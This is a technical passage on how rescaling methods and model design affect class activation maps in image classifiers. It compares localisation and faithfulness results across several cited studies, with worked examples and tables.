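IVR matches max rescaling here because the typical background value is exactly 0. If it were 0.1, max rescaling would turn it into 0.25 and IVR would turn it into 0. IVR therefore sets the typical background value to 0 in every image, whereas max rescaling only keeps raw values of 0 at 0.

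### Results on three datasets

Kim and colleagues tested maps from three networks (VGG-16, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50) on three datasets. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and OpenImages is a collection with 100 classes and outlined objects. The third was ImageNet. These are the averages over the three networks for ordinary CAM, in per cent:

| Rescaling | CUB (MaxBoxAccV2) | ImageNet (MaxBoxAccV2) | OpenImages (PxAP) |
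|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 61.13 | 62.36 | 60.01 |
| Max | 62.37 | 63.50 | 61.37 |
| PaS | 60.23 | 63.57 | 57.21 |
| IVR | 64.29 | 64.18 | 60.62 |

IVR did best on both box tests and max rescaling did best on OpenImages. PaS came second on ImageNet but last on the other two. The differences look small, but the useful range of the scale is also small. A blob fixed at the centre of every image scores 54.4% on CUB and 48.9% on ImageNet, according to Choe and colleagues. On CUB, CAM beats that blob by 6.7 points with min-max rescaling and by 9.9 with IVR.

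The failures under min-max rescaling fit the example with the outlying position. In one test on CUB, almost every image whose raw map had a minimum below −0.07 failed to get a box with an IoU of 0.7. Many of these images did get such a box with max rescaling.

Kim and colleagues attribute the different ranking of the methods on OpenImages to its raw maps, whose minimums vary less relative to their maximums. For VGG-16, the standard deviation of the maximums was about 18 times that of the minimums on OpenImages, compared with 11 on CUB and 12 on ImageNet. But OpenImages was the only dataset they scored with PxAP, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the images from that of the measure. PxAP may lower the score of PaS in particular. If the software caps PaS values at 1, the top tenth of each map is tied, and PxAP loses the ranking within that tenth.

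### How rescaling reorders the methods

The study also covered five training methods that try to improve on CAM, mostly by spreading the map over more of the object. HaS (hide-and-seek) hides random patches of the training images, and CutMix pastes patches from one image into another. ACoL trains two branches and erases from one the regions that the other highlights. SPG trains the network with rough foreground masks derived from its own activations, and ADL drops strongly active regions during training. All five obtain their maps in the same way as CAM. Their averages on CUB were:

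| Training method | Min-max | Max | PaS | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 61.13 | 62.37 | 60.23 | 64.29 |
| HaS | 60.58 | 65.37 | 58.09 | 67.85 |
| ACoL | 59.99 | 59.68 | 59.90 | 61.78 |
| SPG | 57.52 | 59.24 | 56.17 | 61.73 |
| ADL | 61.14 | 63.40 | 59.65 | 63.94 |
| CutMix | 60.83 | 64.14 | 59.90 | 66.80 |

CAM scores half a point higher than HaS under min-max rescaling but 3.6 points lower under IVR. This change moves HaS from fourth place to first. The score for HaS varies by almost 10 points depending on the rescaling method, while the best and worst training methods differ by less than 4 points under min-max.

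This matters for a well-known negative result. Choe and colleagues found that papers had used different rescalings and thresholds, and that the apparent progress since CAM disappeared when every method got the same treatment, mainly min-max rescaling. On CUB, measured with pixel outlines instead of boxes, the ranking also flipped, though by a smaller margin. In their figures, HaS was 1.9 points behind CAM with min-max and 0.5 points ahead with max.

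Kim and colleagues accept that the later methods did not improve on CAM for ImageNet and OpenImages, but write that all of them did for CUB. Their averages support this only for HaS and CutMix under IVR. They suggest that an ordinary classifier ignores features common to all birds because these do little to distinguish species, so methods that spread the map over the whole bird have more to gain.

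ACoL behaves differently from the other methods. Max rescaling gives it slightly lower averages than min-max on all three datasets, and with ResNet-50 on CUB its scores under the four rescalings lie within 0.12 points of each other. This could happen if its maps rarely contain very low values, but Kim and colleagues don't report the maps' minimums. IVR scored slightly lower than min-max in 5 of the 54 combinations of method, network and dataset, three of them with ACoL, although Kim and colleagues claim gains in every case.

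### The labelled images behind the scores

IVR had an advantage over the other rescalings because Kim and colleagues chose its percentile using validation images with known object locations. On CUB, they used the 45th percentile for VGG-16 and the 60th for the other two networks. They used percentiles between the 25th and 35th on ImageNet, and the 5th throughout on OpenImages. Min-max and max rescaling have nothing to tune, but PaS kept its original 90th percentile and might have done better if tuned.

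The use of the 5th percentile for IVR on OpenImages is puzzling. Kim and colleagues report that validation scores fell steadily from the 0th percentile, where IVR is the same as min-max rescaling. That would favour min-max, yet on the test images, IVR with the 5th percentile had a higher average than min-max for all six methods.

Choe and colleagues trained a localiser directly on ten boxed images per ImageNet class, the same images that Kim and colleagues later used to tune IVR. Their network scored 65.6%, compared with 64.18% for CAM with IVR. Training on the boxes may therefore give better localisation than using them to tune the rescaling.

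All four rescalings also benefit from a threshold chosen with the test boxes, which a real user wouldn't have. The wrong threshold can produce useless boxes even from a good map. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) compares results with and without access to the test boxes, using an older version of the measure. For CAM with ResNet-50 on CUB, accuracy was 70.40% when the model and threshold were chosen with the test boxes, and 69.20% when they were chosen with true boxes on validation images. With automatically generated validation boxes, it was 68.93% and 67.98% for two generators but only 22.79% for the third.

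### Removing the negative weights first

The very low values in a raw map come from channels with negative weights. Kim, Choe and colleagues, in *Supplementary material for Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, repeated the comparison after setting all negative weights of the linear layer to zero. For CAM, this gave:

| Rescaling | CUB | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
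| Min-max | 66.85 | 63.17 | 61.31 |
| Max | 66.54 | 62.83 | 61.17 |
| PaS | 65.68 | 64.68 | 57.02 |
| IVR | 67.45 | 63.94 | 61.04 |

Min-max rescaling improved by 5.7 points on CUB, more than IVR's lead over it with the original weights. It also matched max rescaling, as expected for maps without negative values. HaS now beat CAM on CUB under all four rescalings, so CAM's earlier lead under min-max was probably due largely to the very low values in HaS's maps.

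The best rescaling depends on the channel weights. PaS became the best choice for CAM on ImageNet, and min-max on OpenImages. Removing the negative weights has a serious drawback for explanation, though, because the map no longer adds up to the class score.

### The same problem in recent work

Recent papers still use different thresholds to cut their maps. *Region-CAM* (2025) uses 35% of the maximum and reports that its localisation results depend on the threshold. *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* uses 45% for radar images. At 30%, its boxes included too much background, and no fixed threshold suited every image.

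In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) compared CAM and Grad-CAM on 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. The networks end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so at the last convolutional layer the two methods should differ only in Grad-CAM's ReLU. Qiu set the threshold as a fraction of each map's own range, which has the same effect as min-max rescaling, so the comparison is also an unplanned test of rescaling.

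With the threshold at half the range on DenseNet-121, CAM's boxes had a median area 5.92 times that of the radiologists' boxes, compared with 2.80 times for Grad-CAM. CAM reached an IoU of 0.1 in 52.7% of cases and Grad-CAM in 56.9%. Grad-CAM's ReLU probably explains this gap, because it keeps negative values from lowering the threshold. With the thresholds raised so that both methods drew boxes about 1.4 times the radiologists' area, CAM reached the same IoU in 58.6% of cases and Grad-CAM in 57.8%, so Grad-CAM's earlier lead came from where the threshold was set.

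Even the direction of the effect depends on how strict the test is. The higher threshold raised CAM's accuracy at an IoU of 0.1 but lowered it from 14.1% to 5.9% at an IoU of 0.5. Qiu recommends reporting the area of the boxes with every comparison.

### Better boxes and faithful maps

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that localisation can improve while faithfulness stays the same. Each classifier's computation and raw map are identical under all four rescalings, so IVR's extra points on CUB can't come from a better account of what the network used. Insertion and deletion scores would hardly change.

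IVR may hide evidence that a faithful map should show. With the 60th percentile, about three fifths of the positions end up at or below zero, and some of these may have raised the class score. Kim and colleagues conclude that even positive values in a raw map may not help locate the object.

Choe and colleagues explain why a correct map of the evidence can miss part of an object. In photographs of ducks, water fills far more of the image than the ducks' feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for "duck" than a patch of feet. Suppose the evidence is 0.9 for the head, 0.5 for water and 0.3 for the feet. Every threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. They prove that a threshold can separate object from background perfectly only if every part of the object is at least as strong evidence for the class as every part of the background. Rescaling can't fix this if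 it keeps the values in the same order. Training on more photographs of water without ducks could help, because it changes what the classifier learns.

In the X-ray study, Qiu's own method, PACE, localised better than CAM or Grad-CAM but was less faithful to the classifier. PACE multiplies the CAM map by a second map that marks unusual tissue, taken from a network trained without disease labels. It reached an IoU of 0.1 in 63.6% of cases, more than either of the other methods. To test faithfulness, Qiu covered small squares of each X-ray and correlated the resulting changes in class score with the map's ranking. The correlation was 0.154 for PACE, 0.205 for Grad-CAM and 0.223 for CAM. All three values are low, but the order makes sense because one of PACE's two maps comes from outside the classifier.

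Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied the same distinction in brain scans. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers to distinguish three types of tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumours on the slices, but the classifiers did not see these outlines during training. One version had ordinary training, and the other had an additional objective, CGC, which trains the network to make its Grad-CAM map move with the image when the image is cropped or flipped. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, so no patient appeared in both the training and test images.

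| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Map's peak inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation measures improved clearly, but the results for the three faithfulness measures were mixed. Insertion improved, deletion got worse and the removal of whole regions showed no difference. For meningiomas, one of the three tumour types, insertion got worse and deletion improved. The differences in insertion and deletion were no larger than the variation between patient groups, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

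A map that highlights areas outside the tumour may still be accurate in this dataset. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a classifier can predict the tumour type from other parts of the slice, partly because the choice of slice and the visible anatomy differ between types. The ordinary network classified 94.87% of pituitary tumours correctly, but its map peaked inside the tumour in only 7.13% of cases. If the network relied on the surrounding anatomy, a map concentrated on the tumour would score higher on localisation but explain the network's prediction less accurately.

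The MRI study compares two ways of training a network rather than two rescalings, so CGC may have changed what the network uses as well as how its maps look. It covers only one dataset, one type of network and one random seed. Of its two localisation measures, the position of the peak is the same under min-max and max rescaling, but the share of saliency inside the tumour can change. In the example with 100 positions, all the positive values lie on the object, so the object's share is 100% after max rescaling with negatives removed. Min-max rescaling lowers it to 61% in the first map and 33% in the second.

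## What a value in a rescaled map means, and CALM's alternative

A value of 0.7 in a mask looks like a percentage, but the viewer can't tell from the mask what it is a percentage of. The best one-sentence explanation Jae Myung Kim and colleagues could give was that it is the feature value at that position before pooling and softmax, relative to the largest such value in the image. They doubt that even experts would find this helpful.

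*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* traces the difficulty to the fact that rescaling happens outside training. Training adjusts the network so that its raw maps, once averaged and passed through softmax, give good class probabilities. It never divides a map by its maximum, so it doesn't tie the rescaled values to the prediction.

The complaint is slightly overstated for max rescaling. Suppose a ResNet-50 raw map runs from −5 to 20. After max rescaling, 0.7 corresponds to a raw value of 14, so with a linear head this position contributed 70% as much to the class score as the strongest one. After min-max rescaling, 0.7 corresponds to 12.5, which is 62.5% of the peak, so the value is no longer a ratio of contributions. Even under max rescaling, the ratio is only meaningful if the class score has a meaningful zero, and under softmax it has none.

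### The same amount added to every class

Kim and colleagues judge CAM by three axioms from earlier work. One of them, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same maps. CAM can fail this test because adding the same amount to every class score can change the map but not the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores.

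In the toy network, the raw map is [[4,−1],[−1,0]]. Adding 2 at every position of every class's map raises all class scores by 2, so the probabilities stay the same, but the raw map becomes [[6,1],[1,2]]. Max rescaling then gives [[1,0.17],[0.17,0.33]] instead of [[1,0],[0,0]]. Min-max rescaling gives [[1,0],[0,0.2]] before and after the change, because subtracting the minimum removes the constant. Adding the 2 to the bias also leaves the original CAM unchanged, because its raw map excludes the bias.

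*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) describes a change that neither rescaling corrects for, which is raising one channel's weight by the same amount for every class. Every class score then rises by that amount times the channel's mean, so the probabilities again stay the same, but the maps change most where the channel is most active. If the weight of channel 2 in the toy network rises by 3 for all classes, from −0.5 to 2.5 for the class of interest, the raw map becomes [[4,5],[5,0]]. Both rescalings turn it into [[0.8,1],[1,0]], where the two positions that counted against the class are now the brightest.

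Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made a similar change to a trained VGG19. They summed all channel values at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. This leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image, because adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax output. Grad-CAM maps of the class score then highlighted the top-left corner whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze, while maps of the class probability stayed the same. The paper shows only a few example maps. The maps of the altered class score were also accurate, since that score does depend on the corner, but the added term has no effect on the prediction.

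Such a change is easy to make on purpose, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce a large one in a linear head. For one image, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$ is $(p_c - y_c)$ times the channel's mean, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so a plain gradient step cannot change a channel's average weight across classes. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that average towards zero.

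This may partly answer a question that Srinivas and Fleuret raise in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). Adding any single function of the image to all class scores leaves the loss unchanged, so they ask why the gradients of real networks look so orderly. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that the part of the scores shared by all classes reflects an image's contrast and sharpness, although training does not encourage this.

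Subtracting each channel's average weight over all classes before computing the map removes the shared part. Taking the gradient of the class probability, as some Grad-CAM implementations do, also removes it, but the gradients become very small when the network is confident. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), CAM-family methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities.

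### Sensitivity and completeness

The sensitivity axiom requires a position's value to be non-zero if changing that position changes the output, and zero if it doesn't. In the toy network, setting both channels to 0 at the top right raises the class score from 0.5 to 0.75, yet both rescalings give this position 0. Doing the same at the bottom right leaves the score unchanged, but min-max rescaling gives that position 0.2.

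Completeness requires a map's values to add up to the output, and the values of neither toy mask do. The table compares both masks with CAM's exact decomposition of the class score, which is the raw map divided by the number of positions.

| Requirement | Raw map, divided by $N$ | Max | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same map after adding a constant to all class maps | No | No | Yes |
| Same map after raising a channel's weight for all classes | No | No | No |
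| Non-zero wherever a position affected the class score | Yes | No | No |
| Zero wherever it had no effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adds up to the class score, apart from the bias | Yes | No | No |

Rescaling causes the failures of sensitivity and completeness, but these are mostly avoidable. Dividing by the maximum without removing negative values satisfies sensitivity, and printing that maximum beside the map lets a reader recover the contributions. The failures of invariance come instead from explaining scores before softmax, and min-max rescaling fixes one of them.

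Kim and colleagues apply a stricter standard. They take the class probability as the output, and then even the raw map fails all three axioms. A position that raises every class score equally has a positive raw value but no effect on the probabilities. A position with a raw value of 0 can lower the probability of the class by raising another class's score.

How much this matters depends on how the map is used. Someone who only wants to know which positions counted most doesn't need a correct total or a fixed zero, and adding a constant everywhere doesn't change the order. Completeness is therefore irrelevant to them, and min-max rescaling is harmless. The change to a channel's weight, however, can reverse the order of the positions. This is the strongest part of the case against CAM, and it doesn't depend on rescaling.

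### How CALM makes the map a probability

CALM (class activation latent mapping) changes the classifier itself. It assumes that the cue for recognising an image sits at one position $z$, which nobody observes. Two branches start from the network's last channels. One gives a full set of class probabilities at each position separately, $p(y \mid x,z)$ for class $y$ and image $x$. The other gives each position a share $p(z \mid x)$, and the shares add up to 1. The class probability is the sum of the products:

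$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z \underbrace{p(y \mid x,z)\; p(z \mid x)}_{s_z}$$

The values $s_z$ are the map. On a 2×2 grid, suppose the shares are [[0.7,0.1],[0.1,0.1]] and the probabilities of "boat" at the four positions are [[0.9,0.2],[0.2,0.5]]. The map is [[0.63,0.02],[0.02,0.05]], and its values add up to 0.72, the network's probability for "boat". The value 0.63 is the network's probability that the cue was at the top left and the class is "boat".

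An ordinary classifier averages over positions before applying softmax, whereas CALM applies softmax at each position and then sums the results. Adding the same amount to every class's score at one position therefore has no effect in CALM, and this includes the change to a channel's weight that min-max rescaling couldn't correct.

The map's values lie between 0 and 1 without rescaling, but if displayed directly, the map would look almost black. Kim and colleagues use a 28×28 grid, so even a probability of 1 spread across it averages only 0.0013 per position. Multiplying every map by the same number would preserve what the values mean, but dividing each map by its own maximum would not. Mucsányi and colleagues, whose co-author Seong Joon Oh also worked on CALM, point out that the method still has no justification for enlarging the map to the size of the image.

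A large value also doesn't mean that the position was necessary for the prediction. If two positions each have a share of 0.5 and a class probability of 0.9, each has a value of 0.45. If one position's share drops to 0, the other's rises to 1, and the total stays at 0.9.

Kim and colleagues write that CALM satisfies all three axioms. It satisfies implementation invariance only if the position probabilities count as part of the network's output. A network that mirrored its last grid before the final sum would give the same class probabilities but a mirrored map, with both CALM and CAM.

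### Two ways to train it

The training labels give the class but not the position of the cue. The first training method, marginal likelihood (ML), minimises $-\log \sum_z s_z$ for the correct class. The second, expectation-maximisation (EM), first computes each position's share of the total, $q_z = s_z / \sum_l s_l$. In the example, the top left's share is 0.63/0.72, or 0.875. EM then treats these shares as fixed targets and minimises $-\sum_z q_z \log s_z$.

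Kim and colleagues recompute the targets from the current network at every step. In that case the two methods should be the same, because their gradients are identical:

$$\nabla \log \sum_z s_z = \sum_z \frac{s_z}{\sum_l s_l}\, \nabla \log s_z$$

Yet the reported results differ by up to 12 percentage points. Something outside the published formulas, such as the training settings or numerical details, must account for this, so the results are weak evidence that EM is the better principle.

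### Bird parts, erased pixels and accuracy

Kim and colleagues tested the maps on the bird photographs of CUB, which are labeled with 312 attributes and the locations of body parts. A fish crow and a Brandt cormorant, for example, differ only in attributes of the head and wing, so a classifier that tells them apart should rely on those parts. For all 191 pairs of species that differ in at most three parts, the researchers subtracted one species' map from the other's and used pixel average precision to measure how well the absolute difference picked out the pixels of the differing parts. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

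| | CAM, ordinary network | CALM with ML | CALM with EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird parts, all pairs | 29.6 | 27.3 | 34.3 |
| Pairs that differ in one part | 24.1 | 23.6 | 30.4 |
| Pairs that differ in three parts | 32.2 | 28.8 | 36.3 |
| Classification accuracy, CUB (%) | 70.6 | 59.6 | 71.8 |
| Classification accuracy, OpenImages (%) | 72.1 | 70.9 | 70.1 |
| Classification accuracy, ImageNet (%) | 74.5 | 70.6 | 70.4 |

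CALM with EM beat CAM by 4.7 points, and four methods based on pixel gradients scored between 13.9 and 21.4. But rescaling the maps before subtracting them may have put CAM at a disadvantage. Suppose the raw maps of two species are (4,2) and (2,2). Their difference is (2,0), which correctly locates the distinction at the first position. Max rescaling divides each map by its maximum, giving (1,0.5) and (1,1). The absolute difference is then (0,0.5), which locates the distinction at the wrong position. The paper's definitions imply that CAM's maps were rescaled in this way before the subtraction. Subtracting the raw maps would have been a stronger baseline, and it would also have cancelled every shift common to both classes.

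Mucsányi and colleagues also criticise CALM's side of the comparison. Its two maps add up to different class probabilities, so a part that is equally important for both species, relative to the rest of the bird, does not cancel out. They add that the test doesn't measure faithfulness.

The remove-and-classify test comes closer to that. Kim and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked pixels and divided the remaining accuracy by the accuracy after blurring the same number of random pixels. On CUB and OpenImages, this ratio was close to zero for CALM with EM when 10% to 50% of the pixels were blurred, lower than for CAM. CALM's lead was smaller on ImageNet. CALM and CAM explain different networks here, so part of the gap may be due to how blurring affects each network.

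The change to the classifier lowers accuracy in most cases, by about 4 points on ImageNet. The exception was EM on CUB, which gained 1.2 points. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the simpler final step, which leaves more of the computation to the earlier layers.

One practical advantage of probability maps over rescaled ones is that maps for different classes can be added. CALM's map for a single bird species covers only its distinctive parts, and with EM it scored 52.5% in the box test on CUB, against 61.1% for CAM with min-max rescaling. Adding the maps of all 200 species raised the EM score to 65.4%, and the summed map scored 68.0% with ML. Adding CAM's maps in the same way gave 63.4%. However, CAM without its negative weights had located objects about as well, with no change to how the classifier is trained.

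### A second head for the maps

Oh and Noh avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the classifier unchanged. They train a second head on the same channels and use it only for the maps. This head applies a separate sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-S})$, to each class's score, so it makes a yes-or-no prediction for each class. Adding a constant to all scores would now change every output, which gives the scores a natural zero. For the map, they keep only the positive channel weights.

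On CUB with ResNet-50, CAM's average drop fell from 44.17% to 13.86%. In the box test on ImageNet, its score rose from 63.53% to 64.73%. But with VGG-16 on photographs of cars, CAM's average drop worsened from 31.45% to 43.58%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sigmoid, because removing negative weights improved both kinds of score in earlier experiments without a second head. The maps also describe a head that did not make the prediction, so if the two heads weight the channels differently, improving the maps does not improve the explanation of the prediction.

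### Soft-CAM

*Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) instead makes the maps part of the prediction. It replaces the pooling and fully connected layers with small convolutions that turn the channels into one evidence map per class. The network averages each map to get the class score, then applies softmax to the scores.

For ResNet-50, this swaps the order of the pooling and the linear layer, as described earlier, so the new network can compute exactly the same functions as the old one, and its evidence maps are CAM's raw maps. For VGG-16, the change does alter the functions the network can compute, because its non-linear layers now run at each position separately, before the averaging. The class score is therefore exactly the average of the map, even though the head is not linear.

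Both networks are trained with an added penalty on their maps. A lasso penalty adds up the absolute values and pushes weak evidence to zero, while a ridge penalty adds up the squares and keeps many small values. Both also restrict the arbitrary constant that can be added to every class map without changing the softmax probabilities. If two class maps have the values 6 and 4 at a position, subtracting 5 from both gives 1 and −1. The probabilities stay the same, but the lasso penalty falls from 10 to 2 and the ridge penalty from 52 to 2, so training with either penalty favours values near zero, which softmax alone does not.

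The researchers tested Soft-CAM on retinal photographs with signs of diabetic disease, cross-sectional (OCT) retinal scans and chest X-rays with pneumonia. In the two-class versions of these tasks, its accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the ordinary network's. The unpenalised ResNet-50 lost 1.1 points on the X-rays, but because it is equivalent to the ordinary network, the loss probably reflects variation between training runs.

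To measure localisation, they divided each image into patches of 33×33 pixels and counted how many of the 15 highest-ranked patches overlapped with areas marked by clinicians. For faithfulness, they ran a deletion test on the same patches, where lower is better. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Map | Retina photographs: precision | Deletion | OCT scans: precision | Deletion | X-rays: precision | Deletion |
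|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Soft-CAM | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Soft-CAM with lasso | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM and unpenalised Soft-CAM should give nearly the same maps here, apart from Grad-CAM's ReLU and differences between training runs. Their precision is close on the retina photographs and X-rays. The gap on the OCT scans, 0.15 against 0.46, is hard to explain, but it can't come from the map's role in the prediction, because CAM's raw map plays the same role in any ResNet.

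The lasso penalty made the larger difference. On the OCT scans, it considerably improved both precision and deletion. On the retina photographs, it improved precision, but its deletion score was still worse than those of all five methods applied to the ordinary network. The precision figures for both datasets come from few images, because clinicians had marked lesions in only 40 scans and 65 photographs.

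Djoumessi and Berens also compared the penalties on the X-rays. Lasso put the largest share of the map inside the marked boxes, while ridge had the highest coverage of the boxes. They calculated coverage by adding up the positive map values inside a box and dividing by its area. Doubling every value in a map would double its coverage, so the coverage result depends on how they scaled the maps.

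## Scaling each map by itself or all maps alike

In the toy network, the raw map is [[4,−1],[−1,0]] and the class score is 0.5. If every value shrinks to a hundredth, the map becomes [[0.04,−0.01],[−0.01,0]] and the class score drops to 0.005, but max and min-max rescaling still give the same masks as before. For any positive factor $a$ and any constant $b$,

$$\frac{(aM+b)-(aM_{\min}+b)}{(aM_{\max}+b)-(aM_{\min}+b)} = \frac{M-M_{\min}}{M_{\max}-M_{\min}}$$

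Min-max rescaling removes each map's strength $a$ and offset $b$, while max rescaling removes only the strength. Either way, the mask peaks at 1 even if the class is not in the photograph, and equally red spots in two photographs may represent very different amounts of evidence.

The alternative is a shared scale, which applies the same limits to every image's map. A map with a hundredth of another's strength then looks a hundred times fainter.

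### Flat maps that look decisive

Schöttl (2020), in *A light-weight method to foster the (Grad)CAM interpretability and explainability*, warned that min-max rescaling can suggest a distinct decision when the raw map is nearly flat. In one example, a ResNet-50 with two dense layers after its pooling classified a picture of a dog, and the Grad-CAM values ran from 1.029 to 1.358. Min-max rescaling showed the lowest value as deep blue and the highest as deep red. Max rescaling would have divided both by 1.358, giving 0.76 and 1 and an almost uniformly bright mask.

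To measure flatness, Schöttl defines a map's dispersion as its variance divided by its squared mean:

$$\text{dispersion}(M) = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\mu_M^2}$$

The maps (1, 1.4) and (0, 0.4) both have a variance of 0.04, and min-max rescaling turns both into (0, 1). Their means are 1.2 and 0.2, so their dispersions (variance divided by squared mean) are 0.028 and 1. Multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change its dispersion, so dispersion can be used to detect flat maps but not weak ones.

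Schöttl then trained the network with an added penalty on maps whose values are spread evenly. With the penalty, the dog's map ranged from 1.039 to 2.220, and its reported dispersion rose from 0.077 to 0.257. Accuracy on the dataset fell slightly. Both dispersion figures are too high for the formula. Given each map's minimum and maximum, it cannot exceed about 0.02 before the penalty and 0.15 after. The reported figures would fit the standard deviation divided by the mean.

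The network gave the dog a class probability of 0.999 with either kind of training, so a flat map can accompany a confident prediction. Schöttl considers sharper maps easier to interpret. But if the first network used the whole picture, its flat map was accurate and only the rescaled version was misleading.

### Images without the object

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when an image lacks the thing a map is supposed to find. Its maps show where the network responds to a concept, such as stripes, whatever class the network predicts. The method collects example images with and without the concept, averages each channel over the images and positions in each group, and uses the difference between the two averages as the channel's weight. The weighted sum and the ReLU are the same as in Grad-CAM.

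The method scales all maps of a concept between two fixed bounds. For each example image, it computes the contraharmonic mean of the map, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. This mean is closer to the high values than an ordinary mean is. For the values (4,2,0,0), it is 20/6, or 3.3, while the ordinary mean is 1.5. The upper bound $u$ is the median of these contraharmonic means over the examples with the concept, and the lower bound $\ell$ is the median over those without it. The method clips each new map $M$ to this range and then computes $(M-\ell)/(u-\ell)$.

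For the test, the researchers trained a small network on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Every training photograph carried a tag, a coloured square with the letter C for cucumbers, T for taxis or Z for zebras. The tag's size and position were random but known, so the researchers could compare each concept map with the tag's true position. They used 200 images with each tag and 200 without it, and averaged the results over the last three convolutional layers.

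They report three measures. Balanced error is the squared difference between the map and the true square, with errors inside and outside the square balanced. Soft IoU measures overlap from the map's values, without a threshold. The third measure is the map's mean value on images without the tag, where a good map should be dark.

| Tag | Scaling | Balanced error (lower is better) | Soft IoU (higher is better) | Mean value without the tag (lower is better) |
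|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Each image's own minimum and maximum | 0.0419 | 0.3995 | 0.4406 |
| C | Fixed bounds, contraharmonic mean | 0.0449 | 0.4252 | 0.0028 |
| C | Fixed bounds, maximum | 0.0496 | 0.4601 | 0.0001 |
| C | Fixed bounds, ordinary mean | 0.1055 | 0.2459 | 0.0337 |
| T | Each image's own minimum and maximum | 0.0447 | 0.4139 | 0.2668 |
| T | Fixed bounds, contraharmonic mean | 0.0430 | 0.4460 | 0.0012 |
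| T | Fixed bounds, maximum | 0.0584 | 0.4449 | 0.0003 |
| T | Fixed bounds, ordinary mean | 0.0982 | 0.2743 | 0.0169 |

On images with the tag, per-image scaling did about as well as the standard fixed bounds, and it had the lowest error for C. On images without the tag, its maps were more than 150 times brighter. Their mean of 0.44 is equivalent to almost half brightness across the whole picture, far more than one stray hot spot would produce. De Santis and colleagues exclude the Z tag from the comparison because the network never learned it reliably and classified any image as a zebra if neither of the other tags was present.

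This contrast is partly built in, because the lower bound comes from images without the concept and values typical of those images become 0. The fixed bounds made results only slightly worse where the tag was present, which is more informative. But the bounds have to be chosen well, since setting them from ordinary averages more than doubled the error.

The box tests on birds and ImageNet photographs could not have revealed this fault, because every image in them contains the object.

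Scaling each map by itself causes further problems when the map is used to mask another image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method that alters a photograph to strengthen whatever raises a chosen class score. Applied to a photograph of an iguana and the class "school bus", it adds bus-like details that the network never detected in the photograph. The method therefore uses a heatmap as an opacity mask, so that the changes show only where the network responded. A mask scaled by its own minimum and maximum would always show some of the changes. If the limits come from a large set of natural images, the mask can hide every change.

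### Class maps on a common scale

Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, found the same problem in ordinary class maps. They attribute the lost information to removing negative values and scaling each image by its own extremes. In one example, a network that told cats from dogs with 99% accuracy produced a brighter "dog" map for a cat than for a correctly classified dog. The maps also had bright areas for images containing neither animal.

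To fix this, they take the 10th and 90th percentiles of the raw values over a whole dataset and pass every map through the same tanh curve, which should turn these percentiles into 0.1 and 0.9. (The constants in the paper give −0.9 and −0.1, presumably by mistake.) The curve flattens extreme values without cutting them off, and negative values stay in the map. On this scale, the cat in the "dog" map became darker than the background, as expected for evidence against the class.

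To test the shared scale, Li and colleagues summed each map's values and correlated the totals with the class scores. The table gives some of their results for Grad-CAM and for a version that, like HiResCAM, keeps a separate gradient at each position.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM, own scale | Grad-CAM, shared scale | Separate gradients, own scale | Separate gradients, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
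| ImageNet | 0.892 | 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.999 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.754 | 0.995 | 0.686 | 0.999 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.532 | 1.000 | 0.532 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.678 | −0.811 | 0.545 | 0.999 |

The correlations near 1 are unsurprising. With a linear head, the raw map averages to the class score minus the bias, so scaling all maps alike should nearly preserve the relationship. The test also ignores where the bright areas are, so uniformly grey maps would score 1 if their shade followed the class score. The results for individually scaled maps are more useful because they show how much information about strength is lost when each map is scaled by itself. The loss was modest on ImageNet and large on the ultrasound images.

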